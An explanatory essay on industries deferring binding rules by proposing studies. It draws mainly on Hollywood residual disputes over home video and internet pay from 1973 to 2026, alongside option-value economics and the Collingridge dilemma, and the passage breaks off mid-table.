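# Proposing a study instead of binding terms: how industries defer rules for new technology

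## What it means to offer a study instead of terms

Deferral by study means answering a demand for binding terms with research, a committee or regular talks while the existing terms stay in force. For example, in July 2007 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers, wanted its members to get a share of what the Hollywood studios earned from their work on the internet. Nick Counter, who ran the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios, proposed leaving internet pay unchanged for three years while a formal study of the market went ahead. "We don't need a study, we need a fair share for writers," replied John Bowman, who chaired the writers' negotiating committee, in a statement quoted in Backstage's *Pre-WGA Talks, AMPTP Wants Internet Study*.

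In disputes over cigarettes, acid rain, social media and AI, industries have proposed a study when faced with binding terms. Binding terms are duties or payments that an arbitrator, a court or a regulator can enforce, such as a limit on a power station's emissions or a clause in a union contract. A company may offer a study to stall, or because nobody yet knows enough to write a sensible rule, and the wording of the offer rarely shows which reason applies.

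### How Hollywood bargains

Several of the cases come from Hollywood, where pay depends on collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates one contract for everyone it represents. American law requires employer and union to bargain in good faith, but not to reach an agreement. When a contract runs out, its terms continue while the two sides negotiate the next one, as the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*, a guide from the federal labour board, explains. Much of the money at stake is in residuals, the payments that writers, actors and directors receive when a company reuses their film or programme, for instance by selling it on disc or licensing it to a television channel. Bedrossian's *Securing the Future*, an article for the directors' union, put that union's residuals at $416 million in a single year, up from $261 million a decade earlier. Some formulas pay a percentage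 of receipts and others a fixed fee, and every new way of showing films reopens the argument over which applies. The dispute about feature films on television began in the 1940s and ended in 1961.

Under pattern bargaining, the first union's settlement becomes the model for the others. The directors agreed to a residual for subscription streaming in 2014 and tripled it in 2017, and both times, Bedrossian writes, the other unions adopted the directors' terms. If the first union to settle accepts a study, the others may therefore end up with one too.

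Hollywood contracts have customarily run for three years since the 1940s, and TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official* credits that short cycle with letting the unions keep up with changes in the business. A three-year study therefore lasts a whole contract. In 2026 the writers, actors and directors all settled on four-year deals, according to Associated Press' *Hollywood directors reach tentative 4-year deal with studios and streamers* (2026). The studios had proposed the longer term for stability, the actors' union reported in SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026) magazine. Putting a question off until the next contract now delays it by an extra year.

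### Refusals, low offers and disputed facts

A chart that the writers' union drew up on 1 May 2023 shows how deferral by study differs from a low offer or a refusal to negotiate. On minimum pay, the union demanded annual rises of 6%, 5% and 5%, and the studios offered 4%, 3% and 2% (WGA, 2023). That offer was low, but it would have bound the studios from the first day. On weekly pay for screenwriters, the chart records that the studios "Refused to make a counter." They also rejected limits on the use of AI, offering annual meetings to discuss advances in technology instead, and responded to a proposal on screenwriters' unpaid extra work by offering meetings to educate executives. Only these last two replies are deferral by study, and they are a weak form of it, since a meeting need not produce even a report. The chart is one side's account of the talks, but the distinction between these kinds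 of reply doesn't depend on whether its tone is fair.

People whose demand is refused know where they stand, and they can strike, sue or go to the legislature. Deferral is harder to campaign against and easier to accept in good faith, because it leaves the question formally open.

A company can ask for a study without taking any position, whereas disputing the science means making a claim that evidence could overturn. Opponents of an environmental rule often argue that an activity is too small to matter beside natural processes, or that no feasible alternative exists. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of such fights, lists both claims. In practice, opponents often dispute the science and ask for a study together, because a dispute about the facts is a good reason to ask for more research.

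If the parties agree on new interim payments and then study what the permanent ones should be, the study does not defer rules in the sense used here, because the old terms no longer apply.

### Who gains from the default

The default is whatever rule or payment applies until someone makes a new decision. In 2007 it was the writers' existing contract. AMPTP's *End of Day Statement* (2007) explained that the studios would keep paying writers under the 2004 provisions during the study. A study therefore benefits whoever the existing terms favor for as long as it lasts.

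Suppose a new market brings in $100 million in its first year and doubles annually, and the old terms give the writers 1% while they want 2.5%. If a study delays new terms for three years, revenue over that period totals $700 million and the paying side keeps the disputed 1.5%, or $10.5 million, of which $6 million comes from the third year alone. Delay is worth most to the paying side when the technology is taking off, which is also when uncertainty about it is greatest. Back pay would cancel this gain if the parties agreed to it.

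The studios would have kept the difference whatever their reason for wanting the study, so none of this reveals their motive. The default can also favour the other side. Moss (2007) reported in *War of the Words* that the studios were asking that year to replace the whole residual system with one that paid out only after they had recovered their costs. On that point, three years of study would have preserved a formula they disliked. With new medicines, the default works against the manufacturer, which generally cannot sell the drug until a regulator approves it and so has a strong reason to want the studies finished.

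### The case for waiting

Economists have a respectable argument for delay based on option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more information comes in. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compared its two main versions, one from the 1970s about preserving natural environments and a later one about when a firm should invest in a project. In both, the decision is hard to undo, its results are uncertain, and waiting reduces the uncertainty.

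Suppose, again with invented figures, that complying with a rule costs an industry 100, which it can never recover. There is an even chance that the technology will do harm worth 240, all of which the rule would prevent, and an even chance that it will do none. Adopting the rule at once is worth 0.5 × 240 − 100 = 20. Now suppose that a year's study will settle whether the technology is harmful, and that if it is, 40 of the 240 happens during that year. The government then adopts the rule only if the study finds harm, so waiting is worth 0.5 × (240 − 40 − 100) = 50. Waiting is worth more because half the time nobody has to spend the 100.

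If the harm done during the year is 120 instead of 40, waiting is worth only 10, so acting immediately is better. If the study settles nothing, the government faces the same choice a year later with some of the damage already done. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, says that delay gains nothing where ignorance cannot be resolved.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, used a model of a pollutant that builds up over time to calculate how far uncertainty can justify delaying action. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a government would act once the lifetime damage from a unit of emissions equals the cost of eliminating that unit. If future damage is uncertain and none of the policy's cost can be recovered, the threshold rises by a factor of γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that shrinks as uncertainty grows. With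 a discount rate of 4%, no trend in the damage and a volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the expected damage must reach twice the cost to justify action. At a volatility of 40%, it must reach about 3.7 times the cost.

An industry that asks for time can fairly cite those large multiples, but they depend on the policy being permanent and its cost being sunk. Pindyck also notes an opposing effect. Damage can be permanent too, and preventing it early then has a value that the ordinary calculation leaves out. Which effect is stronger depends on the speed of learning and of change. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that in climate models, waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action.

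These calculations assume a single decision-maker who both bears the losses from delay and benefits from what is learned, which fits a negotiation poorly. In a dispute over pay or pollution, the company may have the option to wait while the writers, or the people living downwind, bear the losses. A delay worth 50 to society in the calculation above could still leave whoever bears the loss of 40 worse off.

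*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on when firms should adopt AI, repeats an older warning that postponing a choice creates an option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on losses and a meaningful decision at the end. Open-ended talks do not obviously meet any of those conditions. The OECD chapter found few estimates of option value in environmental policy. In one of them, for Costa Rican forests, option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

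### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, made the best-known argument about the drawbacks of waiting in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that a technology is easy to change early on, when its harmful effects are hard to foresee. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the problems are well known, but the car is very hard to change.

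Collingridge argued that an established technology is hard to change because other technologies come to depend on it, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that some people come to have an interest in keeping things as they are. The technology spreads while a study runs, so by the time researchers supply the missing knowledge, the government or union may have lost much of its power to use it.

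But an industry can cite only the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and leave out the second, that the technology is hard to control later. In 2007 the CBS chief executive Leslie Moonves told reporters, according to Backstage, "We don't know yet where this is heading," which was true of internet television. Collingridge recommended decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and can be reversed easily, not early regulation based on a guess. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, stress his related advice to keep several technical options open so that society never depends on one. On that view, a provisional rule that is easy to change may be better than either a permanent rule or a long wait.

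Croy doubted that this helps much. Keeping correction easy costs money, and if no one in 1908 could foresee smog, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. He argued instead that total ignorance is rarer than Collingridge supposed. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, because so much about the electric car was already familiar.

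The record of environmental law supports him, up to a point. Most of the successes that *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts involved harms that arose in familiar ways, such as pollution from combustion, even where the machinery was new. Regulation lagged and then caught up, which worked only because the environment could withstand the delay. Loosely defined technologies with many uses have been harder to regulate, and AI seems to be one of them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes a strong temptation to wait until the technology's path is clearer, and warns that serious harm may come first. Early rules may themselves become hard to change, which is a separate problem for anyone who cites Collingridge to argue for acting soon.

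### Five questions for each case

Whether a given study looks more like a sensible option or more like a slow loss of control depends on its particulars. Five questions bring them out:

1. Who proposed the study?
2. What applied meanwhile?
3. Was there an end date, and a duty to act on the result?
4. Who controlled the evidence?
5. What followed?

A study of actors' pay for commercials, from the same years as the writers' dispute, is a good test of whether proposing a study is a way to stall. In SAG-AFTRA's *Parties Agree to Consider a Joint Study on Alternate Compensation Models* (2006), two performers' unions and the advertising industry jointly announced that they would consider the study. This is evidence against stalling, since the side with the most to lose from delay thought the research worthwhile. The old contract was due to expire in October 2006, but the parties extended it by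 two years for the study and then, Adweek reported, by another six months.

The unions and the advertisers jointly chose the consultants, Booz Allen Hamilton, from nine candidates, and agreed beforehand that the purpose of the study was not to cut performers' total pay. The firm had 21 weeks from the end of May 2007 to do the work. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Study's Findings to be Considered in 2008 Contract Negotiations* (2007), the negotiators would "consider" the findings in their next talks, a much weaker commitment than a duty to adopt them.

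Joint selection guards against a danger Collingridge saw in expert advice. Genus and Stirling call it the "Kehoe" problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Even a thorough study can mislead when a few experts dominate a field or one side pays for most of the research.

The contract that the unions' joint board sent to members in April 2009 contained the first payment structure for commercials made for the internet. An advertiser would pay 1.3 times the minimum session fee for eight weeks' use and 3.5 times for a year's. But the new rates began only in the contract's third year, about four and a half years after the old contract's original expiry date. SAG-AFTRA (2009) also announced a further two-year pilot study of the consultants' idea, which was to base pay on gross rating points, a measure of audience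 size. It is unclear from the order of events whether the first study led to the internet rates, or whether the unions could have won them sooner without it.

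## Videocassette and DVD residuals, 1971 to 2007

Performers who refused in 2008 to wait for internet terms often pointed to home video. In the 1980s their unions had accepted a share of videocassette sales while the market was small. The same share still applied in 2008, when home video brought in about 56% of producers' revenue, according to a labour lawyer quoted in Backstage's *Current SAG-AFTRA Battle has Roots in 1980 Strike*. The studios had offered a low percentage of a narrowly defined base rather than a study, and each settlement was binding, so the case shows what can happen when a union accepts early terms instead of waiting.

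### Terms for a market that did not exist

Actors seem to have had the earliest terms. The contract that SAG-AFTRA (2014) signed with the studios still has a separate section on "supplemental markets", such as cassettes and pay television, for films that began shooting between July 1971 and July 1980. The Directors Guild of America (DGA) dates its payments for these markets to 1973. That year the writers struck for four months and won 1.2% of the distributor's gross from cassettes and pay television, according to Writers Guild of America East's *History of WGA Contract Negotiations and Gains*. The distributor's gross is all the revenue the distributor receives for a title.

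The 1.2% rate for videocassettes came from an earlier agreement on television, so nobody needed to forecast the cassette market to set it. In 1960 the writers had won 1.2% of the licence fee for films shown on television, and in 1973 they extended that percentage to two businesses that barely existed, one of which was videocassettes. The concession cost the studios almost nothing at the time.

The actors' two unions, SAG (the Screen Actors Guild) and AFTRA (the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists), went on strike in July 1980. By then, about 2% of American homes had a video recorder, and a film on cassette cost between $50 and $90, according to CAFE, a newsletter on history and politics. The unions wanted 12% of the gross from pay television, cable, cassettes and discs (Osofsky and Schneiderman, *New California Gold Rush*, 1981). Some strikers correctly expected the new industry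 to make a lot of money. Jeffrey Kramer, an actor, told the Washington Post that it would be "the most lucrative of them all."

The strike lasted three months and won the actors 4.5%. On cassettes and discs, they would receive nothing until a title had sold 100,000 copies. According to Waterman's *Prerecorded Home Video and the Distribution of Theatrical Feature Films*, a typical film still sold only 10,000 to 25,000 cassettes three years later, and only hits such as *Flashdance*, at 225,000, passed that threshold. AFTRA's Los Angeles branch voted against the deal, partly because of these terms, but members elsewhere outvoted it. Although the unions had foreseen the market, John McGuire, who took part in the talks for SAG, told Backstage that they had not agreed among themselves on what formula they wanted.

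Accounts of the actors' rate before 1986 disagree. CAFE gives the 4.5% just mentioned, while *Actors and Producers Reach Tentative Pact*, a Los Angeles Times report on the 1986 settlement, gives 3.6%. Both figures can be right if they cover different work. The actors' contract treats films that a studio later sells on cassette separately from original programmes, which are made for cassette or pay television. A sales threshold like the one from 1980 still applied to original programmes in 2005, when the actors won a 25% cut in the number of video units that a company must sell before it owes residuals on drama made for pay television, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Unions Secure Historically Lucrative Deal*. And 3.6% is exactly three times the writers' 1.2%, the same ratio that later applied to films on DVD. So the 4.5% with its threshold was probably the rate for original programmes, and 3.6%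 the rate for films.

The writers also went on strike in April 1981, for 13 weeks. Cassettes were one of the causes, but the gains the guild lists from that strike concern pay television and basic cable. The cassette formula did not change, and a disagreement about what it meant continued.

### Whose gross?

Waterman, a media economist, broke down the price of a typical $50 cassette in 1984. The shop kept $15 and the wholesaler $6, which left $29 for the distributor. The distributor paid $9 of that to the company that copied the tape and $5.80 to the film's producer, and used the remaining $14.20 for stock, advertising, other expenses and profit. The writers believed that their 1.2% applied to the $29, which would give them about 35 cents a cassette. The studios applied it to the producer's gross of $5.80, which gave them 7 cents.

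A written term protects the side it favours only if the other side interprets it the same way. The studios calculated the payments, so their interpretation applied until an arbitrator ruled otherwise.

The directors settled first, after the dispute nearly caused the first strike in the DGA's fifty-year history in July 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Movie and TV Writers Vote Industry Strike*. They accepted 1.5% of the first $1 million of producer's gross and 1.8% of anything above that. The writers thought this was too little and took their claim to arbitration. The two sides approved an arbitrator in January 1985 and expected the case to begin on 4 March, four days after the writers' contract ran out.

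The arbitration never produced a ruling. The studios made what they called their final offer minutes before the contract expired, and 72% of the writers who voted turned it down, though only 61% wanted to strike. Naomi Gurian, the guild's executive director, ranked cassettes about fourth among the writers' concerns and first among the studios'. She accused the studios of wanting to punish the guild for filing for arbitration. Nick Counter, who already ran the AMPTP, accused the guild's leaders of misrepresenting an $84 million package.

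The writers walked out on a Tuesday, and a federal mediator had brokered a deal by early Friday. The Los Angeles Times' *Striking Film, TV Writers Vote on New 3-Year Contract* reported, citing sources close to the talks, that the writers had accepted essentially the directors' formula. They also gave up their arbitration claim for 1983 to early 1985, and the studios' concessions included $1 million for a health plan for freelance television writers. Members voted on the settlement six days into the walkout. In its own history, the guild gives the strike's length as two weeks, perhaps because members had stopped working on scripts when the old contract expired, and attributes its early end to opposition inside the union.

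The $1 million was a plausible settlement of the guild's past claims. According to Waterman's figures, wholesale sales of recorded cassettes were $400 million in 1983, about two-thirds of it from feature films. If the writers' contract had covered all of those films, winning the arbitration would have brought the writers about $2.6 million for that year, and more for 1984. The amount actually at stake was smaller because some of the films were too old or came from companies outside the contract, and the guild might have lost. The guild made a larger concession by accepting the formula for future years.

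The actors followed in 1986, asking for their 3.6% to apply to the distributor's gross. They settled for a single payment of $3 million and a rise to 4.5% of the first $1 million of producer's gross and 5.4% of the rest. Domestic cassette sales had reached $1.5 billion the year before. If all of that had counted as distributor's gross on films under the actors' contract, which certainly overstates it, the actors' demand would have been worth $54 million a year and the new formula at most $16 million. They had other terms to defend, and fought off several studio proposals to change how television residuals worked. Beverly Garland, one of SAG's negotiators, said there was no issue "so incredibly big we can afford to walk out."

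Newspaper reports from 1984 to 1986 show that the unions were still contesting the 20% base, and that the actors got the 5.4% rate only at the end of that period. Backstage traces both figures to 1980. The studios may well have been using the 20% base since then, but the unions did not accept it until later.

By the guild's account, writers had their best cassette terms in 1973, when nobody knew what a cassette would be worth. Those terms gave them a percentage of the full gross, but lasted only until cassettes made substantial money. The terms that proved hard to change came from 1984 to 1986, when home video was already a billion-dollar business. These dates do not quite support the warning against signing early in a new medium that people often draw from this story.

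### What the formula pays

These settlements raised the percentages, but the value of the increase depends on the base to which they apply. Under the contract text in the Directors Guild of America's *Supplemental Markets* (2020), when a studio distributes its own film, the producer's gross is 20% of the distributor's worldwide wholesale receipts. The $1 million threshold applies to that reduced figure, separately for each film, so a film crosses it once the distributor has taken in $5 million. The writers and the directors each receive 0.3% of the distributor's gross up to that point and 0.36% beyond it.

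Suppose a studio sells one million discs of a film to shops at $15 each. The distributor's gross is $15 million, and 1.2% of it is $180,000. On the 20% base, the producer's gross is $3 million. The writers get 1.5% of the first $1 million, which is $15,000, and 1.8% of the other $2 million, which is $36,000, for a total of $51,000.

| Terms applied to the same million discs | Writers | Actors |
|---|---|---|
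| Old rates (1.2% and 3.6%) on the distributor's gross | $180,000 | $540,000 |
| Old rates on the 20% base | $36,000 | $108,000 |
| Rates from the 1984–86 settlements on the 20% base | $51,000 | $153,000 |

The settlement was about 42% more than the studios said they owed, but 72% less than the writers believed they had won in 1973. Each side could therefore give its own members a truthful but very different account of the deal.

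Pay television makes a useful comparison, because the writers' 1973 terms covered it as well and nobody reduced its base. The directors' contract still gives them 1.2% of everything that the distributor receives from it. A film that earned $15 million from pay television would therefore pay $180,000 in directors' residuals, against $51,000 from discs. (The directors share both sums with their pension plan and with production managers and assistant directors.)

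### The studios' reasons

The writers' union said in 2007 that the studios had asked for a break in the 1980s because home video was an unproven business. This is one side's recollection two decades later, but evidence from the period supports some of it.

Waterman found that manufacturing alone cost $7.50 to $10 a cassette, and in his $50 example copying took 31% of the distributor's revenue. A television licence has no comparable cost, which is a fair reason to treat the two markets differently. The technology was also risky. RCA stopped making its videodisc player in 1984, and most of the disc market disappeared with it. Rentals made up 80% to 99% of shops' transactions, but distributors had little control over them because American copyright law let a shop rent out a cassette it had bought as often as it liked.

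The 20% figure also reflected industry practice. Backstage quoted a source close to the studios who described it as the average royalty that distributors paid to producers. In Waterman's figures, published without reference to the labour dispute, $5.80 is exactly 20% of $29, and his breakdown for a $30 videodisc gives the same proportion. Under the contract, if the distributor is an unrelated company, the base is the fee the producer actually receives. The 20% rule applies when both belong to the same group, and in effect it treats the studio as if it had licensed the film to an unrelated company.

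But most of the big studios had set up their own home video divisions, so the $14.20 that went to the distributor stayed in the same company. The unions could not claim a share of any profit in that amount.

"Unproven" also describes home video in 1980 much better than in 1984. Americans bought 0.8 million video recorders in 1980 and 4.1 million in 1983, while wholesale sales of recorded cassettes rose from $120 million to $400 million. By the autumn of 1984, about 16% of homes with a television had a cassette or disc player, and half of that growth had come in a single year. Home video was still a small business, bringing in only about 5% of the domestic net revenue from feature films, but after this growth the studios could hardly call it doubtful.

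The DVD made the argument from cost much weaker. In late 2007 Jonathan Handel, an entertainment lawyer, wrote in HuffPost that a disc cost 25 to 35 cents to manufacture, packaging included. He assumed that the studio received about $11 for an average disc, so manufacturing took roughly 3% of its revenue, compared with nearly a third for copying a cassette. Studios still had to pay for marketing, distribution and the film itself. But a formula that deducted actual manufacturing costs would have enlarged the unions' base as those costs fell, whereas the base was fixed at 20%, so the studios kept the whole saving.

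### From tape to disc

No one had to negotiate the move from tape to DVD, because the directors' contract defines a "cassette" as any audiovisual device "now known or hereafter devised" that holds a film for replay on a television or similar device, and it lists discs by name among the materials that count. Such broad wording protects a union against the claim that no residuals are due on a new format, but it also applies the old rate to that format. The DVD's rate had been designed for a product that cost about thirty times as much to make. The studios later used the same rate for internet downloads, which became a grievance in 2007.

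The contract reserves each side's right to make certain arguments in later talks. The studios may argue that pay television has become part of a film's main market and that they should therefore owe no residual on it, and the union may argue for better terms in every supplemental market. Both sides could have made these arguments without the clause, and it does not require them to agree to anything or to review the question by a certain date.

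Old provisions can stay in these contracts for years. The directors' 2020 agreement still contains a promise to form a committee "immediately following" the 2011 negotiations, to discuss how to divide some of this money among production staff.

Another clause ties the terms to the date of filming. If a film began shooting between July 2020 and June 2023, the cassette terms apply to it permanently, regardless of its release date or later contracts. The actors' separate section for films from the 1970s suggests that this is an old practice. Even if the unions had won a higher rate in 2004, it might have applied only to new films, and the studios would have kept paying the old rate on the back catalogues they were then selling on DVD.

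### Why the unions failed to raise it

At first the unions had to defend the residuals they already had. When the studios pressed to roll them back in 1987, the Directors Guild of America held its first industry-wide strike, which lasted three hours and five minutes in the East and five minutes in the West. The writers' strike of 1988 lasted 22 weeks. Carl Gottlieb, who later served on the writers' negotiating committee, recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Then -- and now* that the "unpleasant formula" of 1985 had led guild officers to spend two years explaining residuals to members in private meetings. The guild's list of its 1988 gains includes better pay for cable reruns and money from the studios to audit residual payments, but no increase for home video. The entries for the 1990s and 2001 don't include one either. In 2001 the writers won a payment for scripts published on DVDs, but the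 residual on the film itself stayed the same.

All the main unions tried again to raise DVD residuals in 2004 and early 2005, and all gave way. The directors settled first, as they had twenty years earlier. They concentrated on saving their health plan, which was heading for insolvency by 2008. In the Directors Guild of America's *DGA and AMPTP Reach Tentative Agreement on Terms of New Contracts* (2004), the guild's president, Michael Apted, called DVDs "the wrong issue at the wrong time". The writers and actors also accepted better pay or benefits instead. Nason (2005) reported in *Producers' DVD hot streak intact* that Herb Sargent, president of the writers' eastern branch, complained that the studios had refused to improve an "abnormally low" formula. SAG's president, Melissa Gilbert, said the only alternative was "shutting the town down".

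Members were also earning more from home video every year, even though the rate had not changed. Directors' home video residuals had grown by 54% since 2000, according to the DGA, and the head of AFTRA cited the same growth for actors. It is hard to ask people to strike over payments that keep rising. Edward Asner, who became SAG's president after the 1980 strike, complained that the unions had failed to secure a share that would grow as markets evolved. The share stayed the same while the studios' costs fell.

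Pattern bargaining raised the cost of any concession, because the other unions would get the same percentage rise. According to Handel in HuffPost, the directors' DVD formula paid the same as the writers', the actors' paid three times as much, and the one that funded health and pension plans for IATSE, the film crews' union, paid four and a half times as much. Each extra dollar for the writers would therefore cost the studios $9.50. Doubling the writers' three or four cents a disc would have cost nearly forty cents a disc across the four unions, which he estimated at $705 million to $846 million over a three-year contract.

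That estimate may be low because it covers only U.S. disc sales, while the contracts count worldwide receipts. In his *Statement from AMPTP President Nick Counter* (2007), Counter said that members of the writers' union's western branch alone had received more than $56 million in DVD residuals the previous year, about twice what Handel's method gives for a whole union. With Counter's figure and Handel's multiplier, the cost to the studios of doubling the rate comes to over $500 million a year. Handel still thought the studios could afford an increase, and suggested one of 25% to 50%.

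Counter issued his statement on 2 November 2007, three days before the writers went on strike. He wrote that the size of the DVD proposal was by itself "blocking us from making any further progress." The writers withdrew the proposal at a bargaining session soon afterwards. They may have briefly revived it, but the guild's list of gains from that strike contains nothing on DVDs.

Union members disagree about whether the formula was a disaster. William Schallert, who led SAG during the 1980 strike, told Backstage that "we got a very bad deal." A longtime SAG member, speaking anonymously, replied that actors had made hundreds of millions of dollars from home video, and that in later negotiations the union had judged other things more important. McGuire thought people put too much weight on 1980 and forgot the large gains actors made that year in residuals from free television, then the dominant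 medium. The record of 2004 supports the view that the unions chose other priorities. But by then, one reason for choosing them was how much the unions would have had to give up to change the formula.

The formula very probably still applies in 2026. The DGA's 2020 contract contains it unchanged, including the $1 million threshold, which inflation has made easier to reach. The writers' history lists no increase for home video through 2023. Their agreement of that year, published with annotations by the Los Angeles Times (2023), amends their 2020 contract, so any terms it didn't change carried over. The Writers Guild of America's *2026 Schedule of Minimums* (2026) still has a category for work made for videocassette and videodisc. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported union leaders as saying that the four-year deal writers approved in April 2026 brought more money in residuals, but there is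 no sign that any of it came from a new formula for discs.

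## The 2007 proposal to study internet pay for three years

Writers already had some internet terms when the studios proposed in 2007 to study internet pay for three years. Their union had negotiated the first ones in 2001. The contents list of WGA's *Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2004) includes three side letters (short agreements attached to the main text) about the internet. They dealt with programmes written for the internet, the showing of existing films and programmes over it, and "industry-wide discussions" about such showings.

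The directors' version dates from July 2002 and appears in DGA's *Sideletter No. 15* (2008). If a viewer paid to watch a film for a limited time or a limited number of times, the studio owed a residual of 1.2% of the licence fee it received. The drafters had in mind a rental site called Moviefly. The residual would be calculated on everything Moviefly paid the studio, instead of on the 20% base used for discs.

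This rule fitted rentals, but Apple's iTunes store soon began selling copies that buyers could keep. The studios regarded a permanent download as a home video sale and wanted to pay the disc rate of 0.3% to 0.36% of the distributor's gross. Claims over downloads were still in arbitration on 31 October 2007, according to AMPTP. If a studio received $10 for a downloaded film, the writers got about 3 cents at the disc rate. They would have got 12 cents at the rental rate and 25 cents at the 2.5% they demanded in 2007. The studios described free, ad-supported streaming as largely promotional, and writers complained that they often got little or nothing for it.

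### What the studios offered

Nick Counter and three executives presented the plan to reporters on 11 July 2007, five days before talks opened. TVWeek's *Producers Set For Rough WGA Negotiations* (2007) reported that the studios would carry out the study with the writers', directors' and actors' unions, and that new internet terms would wait until the writers' next contract in 2010. Counter said a shorter survey, such as one of three months, would be "foolhardy" because nobody could tell so soon how new media would affect viewers. In the meantime, the employers wanted simply to extend the existing contract, according to TVWeek's *WGA Salvo Kicks Off Contract Talks* (2007).

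A joint study would have given the unions some control over the evidence, and this one had an end date. AMPTP was much vaguer about what would happen afterward. It promised "valuable insight" but proposed no duty to adopt the findings. AMPTP also assumed part of the answer, because the study was meant to find a formula that, unlike residuals, did not depend on reuse.

Some of the executives' reasons were good. Leslie Moonves of CBS pointed out that a year earlier video on demand had looked more important than ad-funded services, but the reverse was now true. Bruce Rosenblum, who ran Warner Bros.' television business, said the industry needed to learn what viewers wanted and where advertisers would spend. "In 24-36 months, we'll have a much clearer picture," he told Daily Variety, in remarks reproduced by AMPTP (2007). Mark Graboff of NBC told television critics that the studios had "to know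 what the pie is" before they could divide it.

But the writers were asking for 2.5% of internet revenue, so the studios would owe little if that revenue was small, and its size mattered less than Graboff suggested. Profit margins mattered more. If a download replaced a more expensive disc, or a stream replaced a television rerun, a studio could lose money overall while its internet receipts grew. Television reruns also carried a high fixed residual, and Handel (2008), in *WGA Deal*, explained that the studios feared owing both that and an internet payment while audiences moved from television to the internet. These concerns were a reason to be careful about the rate, but not obviously a reason to put off a decision for three years.

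Barry Meyer, the head of Warner Bros., told reporters that ancillary and supplemental markets no longer existed: "It's all just one market." If streaming an episode is part of its original release, the writer's initial fee covers it and the studio owes no residual. This argument did not depend on uncertainty, and market research could not have settled it, because the disagreement was about what writers should be paid for.

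John Bowman, the writers' chief negotiator, replied that the companies had made "hundreds of deals" in new media over the past year, which proved that they had viable businesses. His union called the study a stalling tactic and sent members eight charts showing rising revenue at the big media groups. Bowman also objected that more of the writers' work would be released without payment while the study ran. "We feel a study results in more of our digital stuff getting out there," he said (Gentile, 2007, *Hollywood labor negotiations to focus on digital media payments*).

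Bowman's evidence was weaker than he made it sound. A deal shows that somebody expects to make money, and the revenue of a whole media group reveals little about its websites. When the three years were up, profits from digital media were still elusive, according to the Carsey-Wolf Center (2018), a media research centre at the University of California, Santa Barbara. It cited a 2010 industry report that found "lots of experiments" but no significant revenue yet. The executives had been right that the business was immature, and Rosenblum had been too optimistic about how soon things would become clear, so a study that ended in 2010 might well have concluded that another was needed.

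### The price of refusing

Counter had warned at the July briefing that the studios had "alternatives" if the writers would not accept a study. The study was part of what AMPTP called its Limited Issues Package. When the writers rejected it, AMPTP withdrew the package on 18 July, two days into the talks, and said it would negotiate from its Comprehensive Package instead. The studios' main demand became the recoupment plan, under which they would pay residuals only after recovering their costs.

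Those costs included development, production, distribution and marketing, Today reported. Suppose a series costs $50 million and earns $40 million from its first broadcast and $8 million from reruns and discs. The writers would receive residuals on the reruns and discs under the existing system but none under recoupment, because the series would still be $2 million short of covering its costs.

Rosenblum insisted that this was different from a share of net profits, and Counter said the union already had extensive access to the companies' figures. Bowman was unpersuaded because, by the studios' analysis, even *The Simpsons* did not turn a net profit. The studios stated in their own handouts that 85% to 90% of series fail before reaching syndication, the resale of old episodes to local stations, so many writers could have expected never to receive a residual under the plan.

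Three years of unchanged pay looked generous next to recoupment, because the study would at least have kept the residual system going, while recoupment would have dismantled much of it. The studios may have proposed recoupment partly to make the study more attractive, but they may also have simply wanted it. Meyer had complained in public about terms that were half a century old, and when Counter withdrew the plan on 16 October, he said he was not doing so for "any inherent lack of merit", according to AMPTP (2007). In the same remarks, he told the writers that the studios would not raise residuals for discs, downloads, pay television or basic cable. After three months of talks, the writers were roughly where the old contract had left them, and the studios could present this as a concession.

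By then the studios were also much less uncertain about downloads. In July, Meyer had not wanted to "saddle a new industry" with outmoded concepts. On 31 October, Counter told the writers that a permanent download was "synonymous with DVD" and that any new agreement had to pay for it under the home video formula, which dated from the 1980s. This position is defensible, since selling a copy online is a lot like selling a disc. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody yet knew enough to set terms, and it is the best evidence in this case that missing information was not the only reason for offering a study.

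### What the strike changed

The writers went on strike on 5 November 2007, more than three months after the study was dropped, and stayed out for 100 days. On 29 November the studios offered a "New Economic Partnership", worth more than $130 million on top of the $1.3 billion a year that writers already received, according to AMPTP's *Where We Stand* (2007). The writers, in turn, asked for time to study the proposal. They concluded that it would pay less than $250 for a year's streaming of an hour-long episode, compared with over $20,000 for a rerun on network television, according to their statement in Next TV's *AMPTP Offers $130 Million; Writers Livid Over Residual Rollback*. Talks broke down on 7 December. In a letter to members that day, published in MediaVillage's *MediaBizzBuzz Writers Strike Alert*, Bowman wrote that the studios still wanted six weeks of free streaming and the DVD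 rate for downloads, and refused to cover original material made for the internet.

The WGA later published a chart comparing the studios' offer on the eve of the strike with the deal of 9 February 2008. The table below is based on that chart, with some details from the union's 2008 summary, which appeared in Next TV's *Tentative WGA Pact Sets New-Media Residuals*. Percentages are of the distributor's gross unless the table gives another base.

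| | Studios' offer, 4 November 2007 | Deal, 9 February 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Free streaming of a new television episode | 6 weeks | 17 days, or 24 in a first season |
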